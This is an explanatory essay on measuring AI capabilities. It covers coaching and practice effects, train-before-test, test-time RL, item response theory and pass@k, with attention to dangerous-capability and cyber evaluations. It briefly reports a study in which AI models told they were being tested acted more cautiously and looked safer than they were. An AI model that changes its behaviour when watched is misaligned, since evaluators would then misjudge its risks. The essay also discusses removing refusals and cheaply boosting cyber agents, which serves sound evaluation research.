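Candidates could learn to answer the first two kinds better in four hours at home. Another study found no significant practice effect for the verbal and mathematics questions.

This method, known as within-test practice screening, is easy to run because it needs no course and no second exam. ETS researchers treated a large effect as reason enough to reject a new kind of question, since scores that improve after half an hour of practice will surely improve with coaching. A small effect is weaker evidence that coaching won't work, because scores might still improve after a week of practice, and candidates may be getting tired by the second set, which would hide a small gain.

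Researchers can therefore measure how much preparation affects scores on a particular test, and even on one kind of question within it. Under the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, anyone who claims that coaching has essentially no effect on a test's scores should now provide such evidence. AI testers could get it by giving one copy of a model a set of tasks in a fresh session, giving another copy the same set after it has worked through similar tasks, and comparing the scores. If the scores differ widely, a result from that test means little unless the testers also state how much preparation the model had.

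Testers should be slower than the GRE board to remove tasks that are susceptible to coaching. The board wanted to compare candidates fairly, and it could do without two kinds of question that rewarded practice. But an attacker can prepare a model too. If a model that fails to break into networks can succeed after seeing a few worked examples, that is an important fact about the model, and removing the task would hide it.

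## Giving every model the same preparation before a test

The GRE's board removed questions that reward practice, but examiners can instead try to give every candidate the same practice. This is hard with people, who study as much or as little as they like, but AI testers can do it by training every model on the same examples before the test.

Giving every model the same preparation is meant to even out task familiarity, which is prior training on the kind of task a test uses, without its actual questions. On a test of four-option questions, a model trained on thousands of them will probably beat an equally knowledgeable model trained only on ordinary prose, much as coaching helps a human candidate. Unlike item leakage, this involves no cheating, because the test questions are new to the model. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and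 Emergence*, call such training "training on the test task" and treat it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. The developers of several models, for example, have mixed instructions and good responses into the pretraining text, which makes the models more useful as well as better at tests.

Developers can also make a model familiar with a task through their choice of pretraining text, without writing any questions. Google and Meta chose the text for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures produced models that scored well on benchmarks, or standard tests. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes an experiment that selected documents for their resemblance to a group of benchmarks. The resulting models needed only 55% as much computation to match models trained on a strong existing selection. Selecting for one benchmark often lowered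 scores on the others.

### Older models that catch up

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models (models that have had only pretraining) on MMLU, which has four-option questions on many academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. They divided the models at November 2023, around when developers began to report practices that might count as training on the test task.

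Newer models often use more computation, so the researchers had to allow for that. They estimated each model's pretraining computation as 6 × the number of weights × the number of training tokens. By this measure, Llama 3 8B, a small model trained on 15 trillion tokens, used roughly as much as Llama 2 70B, a much larger one trained on 2 trillion. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

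A is the fraction of correct answers, C is the computation, and r is the score from guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU. The value c is the point where models start to do better than guessing, and α is how quickly they improve after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is random error. If a newer and an older model have equal computation, θ is the only systematic difference between their scores, so θ is the average lead of the newer models.

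Newer models led older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model on the same practice material: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. When they fitted the equation again, the gap on each benchmark was about half a point, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had gained much more from the practice, and some rose more than 10 points from chance-level scores.

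The newer models as a group may still have been better, since the equation compares models only at equal computation. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate that the adjustment reduced the apparent progress at equal computation to a sixth of its original size.

They also created a similar gap on purpose by training one copy of each of the larger old models on the practice material and leaving another copy alone. The trained copies led by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K. Further training for both sets of copies reduced the lead to less than a point.

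Leaked questions could also have produced the original gap, so the researchers changed the format of two other tests while keeping the questions. Testers usually score ARC Challenge and HellaSwag by checking which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation, without showing it a list of options. Scored this way, newer and older models did about equally well. When the researchers put the same questions in MMLU's lettered format, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC Challenge and 11 on HellaSwag. Removing the lettered options from MMLU almost eliminated the newer models' lead on that test. Their lead seems to have come from being better at choosing between A, B, C and D rather than from knowing more.

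The evidence about GSM8K is less clear. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems probably taught the older models some mathematics as well as the format. If so, the adjustment removed some of the newer models' real advantage in mathematics, as well as the advantage they got from familiarity with the format.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers call an ability emergent if small models show no sign of it and larger ones improve sharply. Emergent abilities are a safety concern because tests on small models would give no warning of them. On MMLU, the older models began to beat guessing at about 10²² computer operations of pretraining. After practice on 64,000 examples, they began to beat it at about 6 × 10²⁰, roughly a twentieth as many. Pretraining computation then explained 95% of the variation in their scores, up from 63%.

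At least some of the sudden improvement therefore appeared because small models lacked training in how to take the test. A developer that wants early warning of a dangerous ability could train its small models on the task before testing them, which might reveal a trend that doesn't show up without that training.

### Rankings that agree with each other

Benchmarks often rank the same models differently, even when they are meant to test similar skills. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, examined whether unequal preparation was the reason. For each pairing of 61 models with 24 benchmarks, they trained a separate copy of the model on the benchmark's practice questions, then tested that copy on the benchmark's test questions. They call this method train-before-test and say it measures a model's potential.

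For each pair of benchmarks, they measured how similarly the two ranked the models, using Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and unrelated rankings have a τ of about 0. Without the extra training, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. With the training, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of the time, which halved the disagreements. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, which takes much less compute than training, raised the average only to 0.61.

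To check whether the extra training created this order or revealed it, the researchers ranked the models by how well they predicted recent text before that training. For base models, this ranking agreed well with the later benchmark rankings (τ = 0.78), so most of the order was already there. For instruction-trained models, the agreement was weaker (τ = 0.51).

The table of 1,464 scores also became simpler. If it were exactly rank one, after subtracting each benchmark's average, this formula would reproduce every score:

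score = benchmark's average + benchmark's sensitivity × model's potential

The best formula using one number for each model and two for each benchmark, 109 in total, explained 70% of the variation in the original scores and 86% after training. The number for each model looks like the hidden trait in item response theory, a single ability that underlies every result. Zhang notes in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* that it correlates strongly with pretraining computation, but what it consists of is still an open question.

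Much of it may simply be size. The 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion weights, and almost any test will rank the largest above the smallest. When Zhang and colleagues compared only models of similar size, the benchmarks agreed much less:

| Billions of weights | Average τ, no extra training | Average τ, same training |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
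| 6 to 7 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| 7 to 8 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 9 to 10 | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| All models | 0.52 | 0.76 |

The training helped in every group, but a τ of 0.28 still means that two benchmarks rank more than a third of the pairs of models differently. The method is least reliable for comparing a new model with close rivals, which is the comparison developers usually want. The researchers also left out five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models did not improve with training, so the averages may be somewhat too high.

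### Practising on the test without the answers

Many tests have no practice questions. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, use the test questions themselves but withhold the answers. Their method, test-time reinforcement learning alignment, has two stages:

1. The model repeatedly attempts one question with a known answer, and the training rewards correct attempts. This teaches it the format.
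2. The model attempts each test question 32 times. The training treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that gave it. If 20 attempts give the answer 7, those 20 earn the reward, even if 7 is wrong.

The second stage can fail badly without the first. On a set of hospital cases with four possible diagnoses, a small model that skipped the first stage learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. The second stage rewards agreement, which a model can guarantee by always giving the same answer.

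Wang and Heckel applied the full method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model for mathematics, and to versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned. In published results, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points. After every model had gone through the two stages, the lead nearly vanished, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned ones. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, meaning they were trained on that stronger model's written solutions, kept a lead. That training may have given them abilities the base model didn't have.

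The size of the change is uncertain because the 27-point lead comes from other teams' papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later scores with their own prompt and limit on answer length.

Some of the base model's improvement under Wang and Heckel's method may also be better recall of answers it had already seen. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each question in MATH-500, one of the benchmarks Wang and Heckel used, and the model completed 54.6% of the questions word for word. Even training with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score, but it did not reliably improve the model's performance on newly generated arithmetic. Wang and Heckel did train models on half of MATH-500 and get almost the same scores on the other half, but this can't rule out recall if both halves had leaked.

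Llama models provide cleaner evidence, since Wu and colleagues found little sign of memorisation in the one they tested. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also reports no memorisation effect in Llama, though it does find one in the newer Qwen3-8B. Wang and Heckel tested a small Llama model with a published MATH-500 score of 0.6%, against 50.0% for its fine-tuned version. After the two stages, the scores were 40.5% and 46.3%. The gap shrank from 49 points to 6, which is hard to explain by leaked answers alone.

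The method also raised scores on the hospital cases. Gemma-3-1B went from 21.9%, which is worse than guessing, to 42.3%, and two small Qwen3 models reached about the level of human doctors. Dangerous-capability evaluations often use specialised tasks too, so a model's first score on them could be similarly misleading.

### Equal training is not the best training

Wang and Heckel developed their method partly because results depend so much on the practice material. They trained copies of a smaller Qwen mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of worked solutions, and the copies' MATH-500 scores differed by more than 16 points. Their own method uses one question with a known answer, and changing that question moved the score by less than a point.

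Even small mismatches between the practice and the test can affect the results. Questions in MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, have ten options, but most of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' practice questions had four. The practice reduced the newer models' lead on MMLU Pro only from 3.6 points to 2.4. When the researchers removed six wrong options from each test question, leaving four options, the remaining lead was 1.6 points and no longer statistically significant.

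The same training doesn't suit every model, either. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that their standard settings made several models worse, including Llama 3 8B, so they trained those more gently. With more attempts, they might have found better settings for other models too. Equal preparation makes a comparison fairer, but it doesn't establish the highest score each model could reach.

When evaluators check a model against a capability threshold, its score after standard training is only a lower bound on its capability, though usually a better one than its score without training. Zhang suggests using ordinary scores to choose a model for immediate use and train-before-test scores to choose one for further training.

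### Preparing models for hazardous tests

In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues compared their retrained model with three rival open models that they hadn't retrained or given the same tools. They acknowledge that this underestimates the rivals' capabilities. The underestimate makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to what was already available, so it doesn't weaken their conclusion that releasing it added little risk. It would matter more to someone who used the same results to judge whether the rivals were safe.

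To treat all four models equally, the testers would have needed to give the rivals the same biology training. OpenAI's practice material included several public biology tests, which are no longer fresh tests for a model trained on them. It also included private collections, some of which took more expertise to build than a novice would have. Publishing those collections would let both other testers and attackers repeat the training. The retrained models are also hazardous, and OpenAI did not release its own.

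A government institute could keep a fixed set of practice material, train each model on it using secure computers, publish the scores and delete the trained copies. It would need either the weights or a private way to fine-tune each model, which commercial developers don't always offer. It would also have to remove refusals from every model first. Otherwise, a low score might only mean that a developer's safety training was harder to undo.

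Harmless practice material might be enough to teach the format. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment, training on the general multiple-choice questions also removed the newer models' lead on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag. Testers could train models to find mistakes in ordinary laboratory procedures and keep the hazardous ones for the test. But this wouldn't reveal how much a model could learn from hazardous material. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning substantially raised a genome model's low score. Others had taken that low score as evidence that the model knew little about human viruses.

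Wang and Heckel's method avoids the need for a practice set, but it relies on answers that software can compare and count. They say it is unsuitable for writing code, because two correct programs can look very different, and they haven't tried it on agents. These limits exclude much of cybersecurity testing. In capture-the-flag challenges, training doesn't need a vote because software can check whether the model has retrieved the hidden text. But rewarding a model for solving the test challenges would give it feedback on the tasks used to score it, so testers would still need a separate set for practice.

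## Practice effects and how to tell whether ability has changed

People tend to score higher the second time they take an ability test, even if nobody has taught them anything in between. Psychologists call this a practice effect. Like training a model before a test, it raises the question of whether the ability has changed or only the score.

*Retesting in selection* (Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues, 2007) notes that as many as 25% to 50% of applicants to employers and educational institutions take cognitive ability tests more than once. Across 75 samples, scores rose by an average of 0.24 standard deviations on retesting. That is 3.6 IQ points, or 24 points on an SAT section, about as much as seven weeks of Saturday classes added in Evans and Pike's experiment. The rise was larger when people got identical questions or had coaching before the second test. *Response Time Reduction Due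 to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* (Scharfen, Blum and Holling, 2018) lists four meta-analyses, published between 1984 and 2018, that put the effect between 0.23 and 0.42 standard deviations.

*Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) combined 122 studies of 153,185 people who took tests up to four times, and found that scores stopped rising after the third test. *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) found that working memory scores kept rising until the fourth. Practice effects shrink with longer gaps between tests, but estimates of how long they take to disappear range from about two to thirteen years.

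The possible causes of the gain match Messick's three effects of coaching: greater ability, fewer obstacles such as anxiety, and tricks, which here include remembering some of the questions. A real gain in ability is unlikely, according to the working-memory study, because one sitting is very little practice at something as broad as reasoning. The total score can't distinguish these causes because all three raise it, but the pattern of gains across questions is more informative.

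### What a real gain looks like

The item response model predicts this pattern. It is convenient here to put difficulty on the same scale as ability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right.

Suppose someone with an ability of 0 answers five questions, each with a discrimination of 1. The table shows their chances on the first test and two ways their average could rise by the same amount:

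| Difficulty | First test | Ability rises to 1 | Only the hardest question gets easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 88% | 95% | 88% |
| −1 | 73% | 88% | 73% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% | 50% |
| 1 | 27% | 50% | 27% |
| 2 | 12% | 27% | 95% |
| Average | 50% | 67% | 67% |

When ability rises by 1, the odds of success on every question multiply by about 2.7. The model predicts a different percentage gain for each question, because someone who already has an 88% chance of success has little room to improve. In the last column, ability is still 0, but the difficulty of one question has dropped from 2 to −3 for this person, possibly because they remembered the answer.

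Measurement invariance is the condition that equal ability gives the same expected score on each question, whatever the group or occasion. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, give a formal definition, which for repeated tests amounts to

P(answer | ability, occasion) = P(answer | ability)

In other words, once we know someone's ability, knowing which test they are taking doesn't help us predict their answers. This fails in the last column, where a person with an ability of 0 has a 12% chance of answering the hardest question correctly the first time and a 95% chance the second.

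The item response model can't distinguish a gain in ability from an equal drop in the difficulty of every question, because its predictions depend only on the difference θ − b. If practice made all five questions easier by 1, the results would be the same as if ability had risen by 1. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* describes an experiment with a similar problem. The researchers told AI models that they were being tested and should be as cautious as possible, which made them look safer than they were. A statistic that flags improbable patterns of answers caught at least 80% of the runs in which the extra caution applied to only some questions, but only 35% of the runs in which it applied to all of them. Comparing each AI model with an earlier estimate of its ability caught 84% of the latter.

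Without an earlier estimate, testers need anchors, which are questions that practice can't have affected. If scores on the anchors stay the same while scores on the other questions rise, ability probably hasn't changed.

When scores improve unevenly across questions, a single number for ability no longer describes what changed. The unevenness doesn't prove that anyone memorised answers, though. A pupil who has just learned trigonometry will improve mainly on the trigonometry questions, and that improvement is real.

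### Whether practice raises general intelligence

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists explain this with a general factor of intelligence, g. A test's g loading is how strongly scores on it depend on g. If practice raised g, scores should rise most on the tests with the highest loadings.

The findings of two papers on practice effects by Jan te Nijenhuis and his co-authors conflict less than their subtitles suggest. *Practice and Coaching on IQ Tests: Quite a Lot of g* (te Nijenhuis, Voskuijl and Schijve, 2001) found that tests that depended more on g were less susceptible to coaching but not to simple practice. It also found evidence that both practice and coaching made a set of tests less dependent on g. *Score gains on g-loaded tests: No g* (te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, 2007) combined 64 test-retest studies and found a perfect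 negative correlation between how much a test depended on g and how much its scores rose.

Other researchers have criticised the method behind the perfect correlation, which compares a list of gains with a list of loadings. Estrada, Ferrer and colleagues (2015), in *A general factor of intelligence fails to account for changes*, used a more direct method. They gave 477 psychology students four intelligence tests twice, four weeks apart. In between, one randomly chosen group did 18 sessions of memory exercises, another did 18 of speed exercises, and a third did no exercises. All three groups improved by about the same amount, so the exercises made no difference.

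The researchers modelled the average score on each test as

average score = intercept + loading × average g

If only g changes, the gain on each test should equal its loading times the gain in g. The last column below shows what each gain would have been if g were responsible for the whole gain on the spatial test:

| Test | Loading | Actual gain | Gain if g explained the spatial gain |
|---|---|---|---|
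| Spatial relations | 1.00 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Abstract reasoning | 0.93 | 0.2 | 2.7 |
| Raven's matrices | 0.61 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Verbal reasoning | 0.58 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Abstract reasoning depends heavily on g but hardly improved. When Estrada and colleagues required g to explain all the changes, their model fitted much worse, so they concluded that g did not explain them all.

This result depends heavily on one test, and the study's design allows another explanation. Every student answered the odd-numbered questions first and the even-numbered ones four weeks later. If the even-numbered abstract reasoning questions were simply harder, they could have hidden a gain as large as g predicts. Giving half the students the even-numbered questions first would have ruled this out.

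In 2005, Reeve and Lam reported measurement invariance and stable ability even though scores had risen. *Measurement and structural invariance of cognitive ability tests after computer-based training* (Hermes, Albers and colleagues, 2019) contrasts this with a 2007 study in which Lievens and colleagues found that invariance did not hold. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as invariance. A weak form requires only that the loadings stay the same, and a stronger form requires that the intercepts do too. Estrada and colleagues found the weak form but not the strong one. Their students also kept almost exactly the same ranking on g, so anyone who checked only loadings and rankings would have concluded that nothing had changed.

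Hermes and colleagues studied 15,752 applicants for airline pilot training, who could practise beforehand with free software that closely resembled the tests. Those who practised more scored higher, with diminishing returns, but the relation between the tests and the underlying abilities was the same at every amount of practice. However, the applicants chose how much to practise. The test designers had also made the tasks complex and varied to keep practice from turning them into routine skills, so the finding may not extend to more repetitive tests.

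The most recent study, *Investigating retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Pallentin, Rummel and Danner, 2026), found much larger gains. It tested 203 people three times, and their overall performance rose by about 10 IQ points at each retest. Two earlier sittings are unlikely to have made people 20 points more intelligent. The gains were also uneven, largest in memory and smallest in creativity, which is difficult to explain by a rise in g alone.

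Overall, the evidence suggests that most of a practice gain comes from something narrower than g, but a narrow gain can still be useful. Estrada and colleagues quote James Flynn, who studied the long-term rise in IQ scores, as arguing that a failure to match the pattern of g "will not make the gains go away", and they suggest that the final test is whether people perform better in real life. Similarly, a model that has improved at only one kind of cyberattack may still have become more dangerous.

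### Item response models of AI tests

AI models have something like g, the general factor in human intelligence. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. Although model size probably explains some of this, as in the train-before-test experiments, testers could use the finding to ask whether a new prompt, tool or round of training raised the general factor or only the scores on certain tasks.

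The closest work so far concerns scaffolds. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed public results from two benchmarks for AI agents. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks that agents do on a command line. Bulut's model for the logarithm of the odds of success is

log-odds = model + scaffold + pair − task difficulty

The pair term is how much better or worse a model does in a particular scaffold than the separate effects of the model and the scaffold would predict. If it were always zero, each scaffold would help every model equally.

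On SWE-bench Verified, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data could hardly separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold. Among the 35 runs with enough overlap to separate them, differences between models accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, differences between scaffolds for 14%, and specific pairings of model and scaffold for 5%. On Terminal-Bench, where many more models had run in several scaffolds, the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%. On both benchmarks the pairing effect was too large to be chance, but leaving it out made predictions only slightly less accurate. Bulut could predict a new pairing's score to within about 4 to 7 percentage points from the model's runs in other scaffolds and the scaffold's runs with other models.

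*Agent psychometrics* (2026) had separated models from scaffolds in a similar way. Its estimates of model ability correlated at 0.974 with results from Terminus 2, a scaffold in which the benchmark's creators had run all the models. The estimates were partly based on those results, but when Bulut left them out, the correlation was still 0.95.

A scaffold can have a substantial effect even if it accounts for only a small share of the variation, because the models on a leaderboard differ enormously. On Terminal-Bench, moving from an average scaffold to one a standard deviation better would raise a 50% chance of success to about 62%. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found differences of up to 30 points between scaffolds running the same model on SWE-bench Verified.

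Bulut's model gives each task the same difficulty in every scaffold, so it assumes measurement invariance between scaffolds rather than testing it. The assumption would fail if, for example, a scaffold with a web browser helped only with tasks whose solutions are online. Testing it would require another term in the equation for the extra effect of each scaffold on each task. If invariance held, this term would always be zero.

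In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) ran such a test, but on translations. They gave about 100 models the same questions in up to 11 languages and used the questions with the most stable difficulty rankings as anchors. After adjusting for how much harder each language was overall, they found that particular questions had become easier or harder in translation. Testers could use the same method with scaffolds or prompts in place of languages. The method's weak point is the choice of anchors, because a question can keep its place in the ranking while becoming easier along with all the others.

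*CurveShift (2026)* examines whether AI progress raises success evenly across tasks. On tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, success on hard tasks rose by 9 percentage points a year more than general improvement explained. Newer models had also run in newer scaffolds, so either the models or the scaffolds could have caused the extra gain. Hard problems showed a similar extra gain on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that uses no scaffold, which suggests that at least some of the gain on METR's tasks came from the models.

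Leaked questions have received less direct attention. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted a more elaborate item response model to 41,871 questions from 11 benchmarks. It includes a guessing rate, the chance that even a very weak AI model answers a question correctly. Many questions had unusually high rates, which they treat as a warning sign of leakage. But a question whose wrong options are easy to rule out would also have a high rate, and distinguishing the two causes would require a comparison with fresh questions.

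None of these studies tests measurement invariance between elicitation conditions, or between leaked and fresh questions, although the method exists and some existing study designs are suitable. For example, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) varied the model and the scaffold independently on a fixed set of tasks. Any such test also needs results for each question, which *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues evaluators should always publish.

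### Few models, many of them related

Item response models were designed for thousands of people answering a few dozen questions, whereas AI benchmarks have far more questions and far fewer test-takers. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, warn that this makes the usual estimates less reliable, and Bulut notes that they found poor estimates of question properties with 30 test-takers. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found similar instability when it used half of its models to pick the 25 questions on one benchmark that best separated strong models from weak ones. In the other half, those questions kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. Statistical limits on extreme estimates raised this to 68%.

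The models also assume that, at a given level of ability, success on one question doesn't affect the chance of success on another. This seems roughly true of ordinary benchmarks. In *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), only about 1% of pairs of questions on two benchmarks were linked strongly enough to exceed a common threshold. But elicitation can create links. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) found them when questions shared a prompt. One Llama model copied the answer letters from the worked examples it had seen. In a cyber range, the tasks themselves are linked, because an agent that fails to get into the first machine can't attempt the rest.

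AI models are also not a random sample, and *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that even the population they come from is difficult to define. Ten models from one developer may share most of their training text, so a question that leaked to one probably leaked to all ten. If it leaked to every model in the study, the analysis would classify it as easy.

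Testers can avoid some of these problems by studying one model at a time. They could run fresh copies of it many times on each task, with and without tools, and calculate how much the tools change the log-odds of success. If tools raised success from 20% to 40% on one task and from 50% to 73% on another, the log-odds would rise by about 1 on both, as they would after a general gain in ability. If success on a task went from 20% to 95%, the log-odds would rise by more than 4, and testers should check whether the model had used the tools to find a published solution.

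This would require many attempts per task. At a success rate of 50%, even 100 attempts leave a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and Terminal-Bench specifies only five attempts per task. We also can't use a task that the model always fails under both conditions to measure the size of the change, and many of the hardest dangerous-capability tasks may be like this.

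## Scaffolds, tools and the compute spent on each attempt

Running a model many times on each task makes its score more precise, but attackers can also try repeatedly and may need only one attempt to work. Repeated attempts are one of several techniques that raise a model's score without changing its weights.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such techniques by estimating by what factor training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. They called this factor the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model scores 40% alone and 50% with a search tool, and a model trained with five times as much compute scores 50% without the tool. The tool's compute-equivalent gain is then 5. Most of the techniques in the survey had gains above 5, and some exceeded 20. The survey included no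 new experiments, and it predates agents that can work productively for hours.

### What testers can add to a model

The technique that takes the least effort and compute is a better prompt, such as one that tells the model to plan before it acts. This requires some thought and a few extra tokens. Tools such as a command line or a web browser take more of both, because testers must build a secure environment for them and the model must process whatever the tools return.

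A scaffold runs a model and its tools in a loop. In ReAct, one of the simplest scaffolds, the model takes an action, sees the result and repeats. The record of the work grows with each step and eventually exceeds the amount of text the model can take in at once. Many scaffolds therefore use compaction, in which the model replaces the older part of the record with a summary. Some scaffolds also use several agents, each of which uses its own tokens. METR's Triframe scaffold, for example, calls an advisor agent before every action, and other scaffolds have copies of a model criticise each other's work.

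A more elaborate scaffold doesn't always help. Anthropic and OpenAI built the coding scaffolds Claude Code and Codex for their own models, but METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 beat METR's default scaffolds running the same models. This result is compatible with the 30-point gaps between scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified if a bad scaffold can greatly lower a score but refining a competent one adds little.

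### The chance that at least one attempt succeeds

Testers who allow several attempts usually report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a task has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 10% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 41% chance of at least one success in 5 attempts and a 65% chance in 10. The number of attempts allowed can therefore matter as much as the choice of model. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used 12 attempts in its cybersecurity tests of o3 and o4-mini, while Anthropic used 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model with a 10% chance per attempt on every task would score 72% with 12 attempts and 96% with 30.

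Testers don't know p, so they make n attempts, count the c that succeed and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Suppose 3 of 12 attempts succeed. There are 792 ways to choose five of the 12 attempts, and 126 of those choices contain only failures. So pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or 84%.

A model's average success rate isn't enough to calculate its pass@k for a whole test. A model with a 50% chance of solving every task on each attempt has a pass@10 of 99.9%, but one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass@10 of only 50%. Both solve half of their attempts on average, so testers need repeated attempts at each task to tell them apart.

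### When a lucky attempt is useful to an attacker

Pass@k matches a real threat when the attacker can recognise success and try again after failure, as is often the case in cybersecurity. Someone trying to decrypt a stolen file knows when the text becomes readable, and can start again from a fresh copy as often as they like. Wei and colleagues call such a setting non-stateful. In a stateful setting, failures have lasting effects. For example, a login page may lock the account, or a network may block the attacker's address. The attacker may then get only one attempt, so pass@1 is the better measure.

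Pass@k also overstates the threat if the attacker can't tell which attempt worked. Suppose a model writes ten different plans for a laboratory procedure, each with an independent 10% chance of working. There is a 65% chance that at least one works, but a novice who picks one at random has only a 10% chance of success. Trying all ten would take ten times as much laboratory work.

An imperfect checker recovers part of the difference. Suppose the novice asks a second model to check the plans, and it accepts every correct plan but also 20% of the wrong ones. Of every 100 plans, it accepts the 10 that work and 18 of the 90 that don't, so an accepted plan has about a 36% chance of working. Generating a thousand plans would not raise that figure, but a checker that accepted fewer wrong plans would.

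In other cases pass@k is too low because it assumes independent attempts, whereas a person who fails usually tries something different next time. Wei and colleagues imitated this by having the model read its last failed attempt and add advice to its own instructions before trying again, which solved more tasks than the same number of independent attempts. An attacker with many possible victims may also need only one success, even if each victim allows only one attempt.

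### An improved agent for under $36

The same study measured how much an attacker could improve a cyber agent with a small budget and no outside help. The agent used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight coding model, in an existing scaffold. The main test was 36 capture-the-flag tasks from a competition for high-school students. The agent solved 58% of them with up to 20 rounds of interaction and one attempt per task.

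Wei and colleagues then allowed eight hours of computation, costing less than $36, on one H100, a high-end AI chip. They tried more attempts, longer attempts, rewritten instructions, a redesigned scaffold and some fine-tuning. The best method, rewriting the instructions after each failure, raised the score by more than 40% of its original value, to above 81%. More attempts and longer attempts also helped, though with diminishing returns. In long attempts, the agent often got stuck repeating the same command.

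The gain is less dramatic than it sounds, because the 58% came from single attempts and the improved score allowed several. Some of the gain came from retrying, which an attacker couldn't do against a system that locks them out. The tasks were also fairly easy. Still, the result is a serious problem for anyone who clears a model on the basis of single attempts, since almost any attacker could afford $36. Wei and colleagues recommend that testers increase the number and length of attempts until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped.

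### One long attempt or ten short ones

Testers with a fixed budget can spend it on one long attempt or divide it among several short ones. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the two at the AI Security Institute, or AISI. They tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. The table gives the average share of tasks solved when one attempt got the whole budget and when ten attempts got a tenth each:

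| Benchmark | Subject | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 63% | 65% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 67% | 70% |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 66% | 72% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Academic questions | 42% | 61% |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 50% | 78% |

When the budget is divided among ten attempts, the model gets credit if any of them succeeds. The gains were largest on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where a real user would find it hardest to tell which answer was right. A patient given ten pieces of medical advice, one of them excellent, is not much better off than a patient given one. Dividing the budget helped much less on the coding tests, where a user can often run the program to see if it works.

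Long attempts raise the same problem, because the models could submit up to 999 answers in each. In one version, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and resubmitting then raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 25 points, compared with 9 without that feedback. In the other version, they told it only that they had saved its answer, but still gave credit if any answer was right. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

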